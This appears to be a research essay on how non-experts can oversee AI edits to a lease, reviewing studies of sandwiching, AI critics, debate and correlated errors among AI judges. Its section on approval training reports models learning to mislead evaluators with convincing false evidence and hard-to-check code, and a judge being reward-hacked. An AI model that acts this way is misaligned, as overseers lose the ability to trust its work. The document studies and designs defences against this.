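Someone who knows how the software ranks edits can exploit the ranking. If the software hides edits with an expected loss under $20, a landlord could make five changes that each cost the tenant $18 on average. The tenant would lose an average of $90 in total, and none of the changes would appear on the list.

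Ranking the edits without hiding any of them would reduce these risks, but most tenants still won't read to the end of the list. Spot checks are unlikely to catch what they miss in a single lease. In the example with 200 edits, the checker leaves about 178 unflagged, including an average of 0.3 edits that matter. A tenant who read five of the 178 at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding an edit that matters.

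## Oversight by people who cannot judge the text

A tenant with 22 flagged edits still has to decide which to accept. Research on scalable oversight studies this kind of decision, although most experiments ask people to judge a model's answers to questions, not its edits. The two tasks are similar because accepting an edit means accepting the claim that the new clause gives the tenant the rights they agreed to.

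### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*, for tasks where a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts score the result at the end. For example, tenants would revise a lease with an AI system, and housing lawyers would then check what the tenants had approved.

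Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered multiple-choice questions from specialized exams and questions about long stories that they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat with a model that often made mistakes. The researchers used known correct answers in place of experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
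|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one unusually able participant from each group. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a tenant never does. Even at the highest possible confidence, the group's combined answers to the exam questions were wrong 19% of the time.

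Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, got a more discouraging result with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language. They told 192 lay people that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers.

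Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the earlier data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. Participants may have done well mainly by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. A tenant who knows nothing about deposit disputes could only trust the model, which amounts to approving every edit.

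In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by the model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The models date from 2023. A current one might write a better list, but a better list would not remove people's tendency to favor an answer they have already seen.

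### AI critics

A *critic* is a model that looks for faults in work so that a person can judge it better. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that AI criticism helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including summaries that other people had written to mislead them.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI models to critique computer code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The AI critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

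A useful criticism of an edit would give the tenant something to check, which a warning like "The new wording may be ambiguous" does not. If the criticism is "If a pipe bursts, draft 1 lets the landlord charge you for the floor," the tenant can test it against two sentences.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this sort of help on debt collection cases in Los Angeles. The AI assistant checked each case file against seven legal requirements and quoted the passages behind each recommendation. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. But the students had legal training, and experts had already decided what to look for.

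AI help can also make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On questions the model got wrong, groups of three people were right about 36% of the time without AI help and about 21% with it. AI help was associated with better answers on questions the model got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

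The way an assistant presents its help seems to affect how much people rely on it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too heavily on an assistant that gave its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations prevented this, but the benefit disappeared as people gained practice. A lease tool could therefore show the tenant the old and new clauses and ask for their judgment before giving its own.

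### Debate before a lay judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. For the deposit clause, one system would argue that draft 1 preserves the tenant's rights and the other that it doesn't.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the results since then as mixed. Short debates did not help in the first experiments. Debate later worked better when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The less favorable results apply to a tenant, who has both versions of the lease.

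Carro and colleagues tested 507 lay participants on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but an adviser who argued for only one answer did not raise accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). There were only two possible answers, so people who had heard a debate were still not much better than chance. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, at 65.3%.

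Debate may be most useful when the model is wrong. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants AI-written arguments for both answers. The arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

A full debate may also be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. Debate helped in three pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

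This is encouraging for document review. Someone who claims that two clauses differ can prove it with one situation in which they lead to different results, so the tenant doesn't need to hear three rounds of argument about the burst pipe.

### Models trained to win approval

Companies commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. If the raters miss an error, the training can reward it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch.

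They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward for answers came from a model of human ratings. The reward for programs came from two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

| Task and source of the reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
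|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was barely more correct. The trained models gave more convincing false evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass the few tests an evaluator tried. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

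AI judges have the same weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in preliminary runs the critic learned to win by writing long critiques, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words.

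None of these experiments involved editing a document. They don't show that current commercial models conceal changes, or that approval training causes the meaning shifts found in AI edits. A model could delete "caused by the tenant" because shorter sentences are common in its training data. Wen and colleagues also used models with about 7 billion parameters and gave evaluators little time.

The experiments show that approval can be a poor guide to quality, especially once a model has trained on that approval. The reason a model gives for an edit is also an argument for approving it, so a convincing reason is weak evidence that the edit is safe.

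### A workflow for the tenant

The tenant could combine several safeguards, each aimed at a different failure. Nobody seems to have tested the whole combination.

| Part | Failure it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline in the tenant's own words | Losing track of the original terms | Untested |
| Protected passages | Changes nobody requested | Tested on configuration files, but not on leases with lay users |
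| Separate edits with reasons | Changes the tenant doesn't notice | Partly tested on short emails |
| Scenario questions | Changes the tenant sees but doesn't understand | Untested |
| A second model that receives only the two texts | Reliance on the drafting model's account | Tested on short passages and puzzles, but not in this workflow |
| Referral to an expert | Questions the tenant cannot answer | Untested for leases; mixed results elsewhere |

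Before any AI editing, the tenant writes a baseline of what they think they agreed to, such as "I pay only for damage I caused, and I get the rest back within 30 days of moving out." Doing this for the ten terms they care about most might take 20 minutes. It may also show them that the agreed deposit clause has no start date for the 30 days, which they can settle with the landlord before an AI system fills one in.

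The case for this step comes from a different kind of work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which AI critics checked code, charts and other output. In some of the errors that every critic missed, the work was technically correct but did not match what the user wanted and had never stated. A written baseline gives a checker something to compare the work with. The baseline can still be vague or mistaken, and the landlord has not agreed to the tenant's paraphrase, so the tenant should keep the original clause too.

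An ordinary program can lock the clauses that need no revision and check that no character in them has changed. This takes almost no effort once the tenant has chosen what to lock. The program has to enforce the lock, because models with file-editing tools did no better over long chains of edits when they could still rewrite everything. An edit to a definition elsewhere can still change what a locked clause does. Locking also preserves any faults already in the clause, and known faults tend to survive when nobody is responsible for fixing them.

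For passages the model can still edit, the tenant can tell it to preserve the level of certainty, the conditions and the deadlines. These instructions reduce changes to those details but do not eliminate them, so the edits still need review.

**Separate edits with reasons.** The model proposes each change individually, with a one-sentence reason, and the tenant accepts or rejects it. For *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built a similar editor called InkSync. They tested it with 35 people customizing short emails, and deliberately made the model suggest false information about half the time.

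When participants could accept or reject each edit, they kept out only 23% of the inaccurate ones. With warnings about new information and suggested web searches, they kept out 44%. When someone also audited the finished email, the two stages together caught 73%. Each check took 44 seconds on average, so checking 200 edits to a lease would take almost two and a half hours.

InkSync's warnings would also miss the first harmful edit to the deposit clause, because they appear when an edit adds information, and deleting "caused by the tenant" adds none. A lease tool would also need to warn when an edit removes a condition. A harmless-sounding reason for the deletion could also reassure the tenant.

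**Scenario questions.** The software puts the same practical questions to both versions and shows the tenant the answers that differ.

| Question | Baseline | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays if the damage was there before the tenant moved in? | The landlord | The tenant |
| When must the landlord return the deposit if there is no inspection? | Within 30 days | No clear deadline |
| Who sets the repair cost if the two sides disagree? | Not stated | The landlord |

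A tenants' organization could write one list of questions for thousands of leases, which would keep the cost per person low. The closest evidence is mixed. Worledge and colleagues got good results from a fixed list of legal requirements, but the research points in Recchia and colleagues' study did not help lay people. Scenario questions might work better because the software answers them for both versions and the tenant only has to consider the differences.

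The list will miss any situation its writers did not foresee. Models also handle unusual contract terms much less reliably than standard ones, so a model may answer from what leases usually say and give "the landlord" for both versions. Requiring it to quote the words that support each answer should make this error easier to notice.

**A second model** receives the baseline and the new draft, without the chat or the drafting model's reasons, and lists situations in which the two versions give different results. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one independent critique can be useful, and a checklist greatly reduced false approvals in Kaliutau's tests. The direct cost is usually less than a cent per comparison.

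Keeping the second model out of the chat also protects it from pressure. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that the median model gave up its own choices in about 91% of trials when a user pushed back. But a model that has only the two texts can't tell which changes the tenant requested, so it will flag those too.

**Referral to an expert.** The tenant sends a lawyer the few changes that could be expensive or that the other checks could not settle. A $150 legal review of the first deposit edit alone would cost more than the $90 expected loss from that edit, so it makes more sense to send several doubtful edits together. The lawyer can then also see how they interact.

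Deciding what to refer is difficult. Jain and colleagues used the AI system's answer when its confidence was high and asked people when it was low. Accuracy was 87.7% for the AI system alone, 89.3% with this method, and 91.3% when the people also had the evidence the system had found. Those people were not experts, and a housing lawyer should do better. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 arrangements for choosing between human and AI answers, and even the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than always using the better of the two sources.

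Referring only uncertain cases also fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automated judges that hand off uncertain cases, warns against making any such judge the sole authority on consequential decisions. It would be safer to refer any change that affects deposits, repairs or termination rights, even if every model rates it harmless.

### What a clean audit shows

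An expert can also check a random sample of edits, including ones that no software flagged. Suppose a housing lawyer examines 60 randomly chosen edits from a large collection and finds no harmful change. If the true rate of harmful edits is *p*, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. This is the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate a clean sample would be less than 5% likely. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation, which is 5% here.

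A rate of 5% would mean ten harmful edits in a lease with 200 edits. Ruling out a rate above 1% requires checking 299 edits and finding none harmful. At two minutes per edit, that would take the lawyer about ten hours, compared with two hours for 60 edits.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyer recognizes every harmful edit. If they recognize only 80%, finding none in a sample of 60 is consistent with a true rate of about 6%. If all 60 edits come from one lease, they are weak evidence of how the AI system handles other leases. One edit from each of 60 leases would be a better test.

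This kind of audit is therefore more useful to a company or tenants' organization than to one tenant. If the 60 edits came from a single lease with 200 edits, as many as eight of the other 140 could still be harmful at the same confidence level.

### Tired reviewers, shared blind spots and unclear intentions

Even trained reviewers make mistakes when they have too little time. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court had to verify more than a dozen requirements in each debt case, and spent an average of four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% should have led to a smaller award.

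A tenant who spends two minutes on each of ten items in each of 20 drafts would need almost seven hours. Showing only the scenario questions whose answers have changed might reduce this to one item per draft, or 40 minutes in total. The tenant may then stop paying attention because most drafts need no decision. A tool could occasionally insert a harmless test change to see whether the tenant notices, but this too is untested.

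Adding more AI checkers is cheap, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula shows how many independent judges they were worth:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Reading a model's internal activity instead of its answers doesn't seem to help either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that errors in these readings are at least as correlated as errors in the answers.

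People provide more independent judgment than a second model does. In Shi and colleagues' data, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models. This is a good reason to have the tenant answer the scenario questions before seeing an AI answer, even if the tenant is less accurate overall. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. A tool's developer could do this with edits that lawyers have already reviewed.

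The objection about intentions is harder to answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) assumes that non-experts can neither fully specify what they want nor reliably check the result. Wu's experiments suggest that people may not even remember what they chose. Fifty people picked the better of two AI responses, and the next page sometimes showed the one they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." They missed 91% of the swaps, and some then praised details found only in the rejected response.

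The participants were judging unfamiliar text with little at stake, and a tenant would probably remember a negotiated deposit clause better. But if an AI system presented draft 3 as "the terms you agreed to", the tenant might accept the claim and even find reasons for it. The baseline should therefore be in a file the AI system cannot edit.

Scenario questions can also help people work out what they want. A tenant may have no opinion on "allocation of liability for pre-existing damage" but a firm one on whether they should pay for a stain left by the previous tenant. If the tenant answers "I don't know", the tool should record that instead of inventing a preference. The tenant can then ask the landlord or a lawyer.

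### An experiment on long draft chains

Sandwiching could test the whole workflow. Lay participants would first negotiate ten terms of an imaginary lease and answer 20 scenario questions about what they had agreed. Over the next two weeks, they would ask an AI system for 20 revisions, such as plainer language or a new rule about bicycles. Laban and colleagues have already measured chains of this length in DELEGATE-52, but no one approved the drafts.

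The researchers would plant six harmful changes at different points and leave the model's own errors in place. They would randomly assign participants to one of five groups:

- a redline and the AI system's summary of its edits
- a redline alone
- the full workflow
- the full workflow without scenario questions
- the full workflow without the second model

At the end, housing lawyers who did not know which group each participant was in would compare the approved lease with the terms the participant had recorded at the start. To give participants a reason to care, the researchers could draw a situation at random, such as a burst pipe, and base each participant's bonus on how the approved lease handles it.

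The main measure would be the share of participants whose final lease contained none of the planted changes. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% between two groups requires about 95 people per group, or 475 across five groups. The researchers should also record the time spent, the harmless edits rejected and the requested changes completed, because a tenant who rejected everything would avoid every harmful edit but get no use from the AI system. Comparing early drafts with late ones would show whether participants tire.

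Six planted changes may make participants more suspicious than real tenants, so some participants in each group should get a chain with no planted changes. The experiment also needs a condition with no human reviewer, in which the second model alone accepts or rejects every edit. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants did worse than the model they were checking. If the same happened here, the workflow would need to give the tenant a different job, such as stating what they want and deciding the few questions only they can answer.
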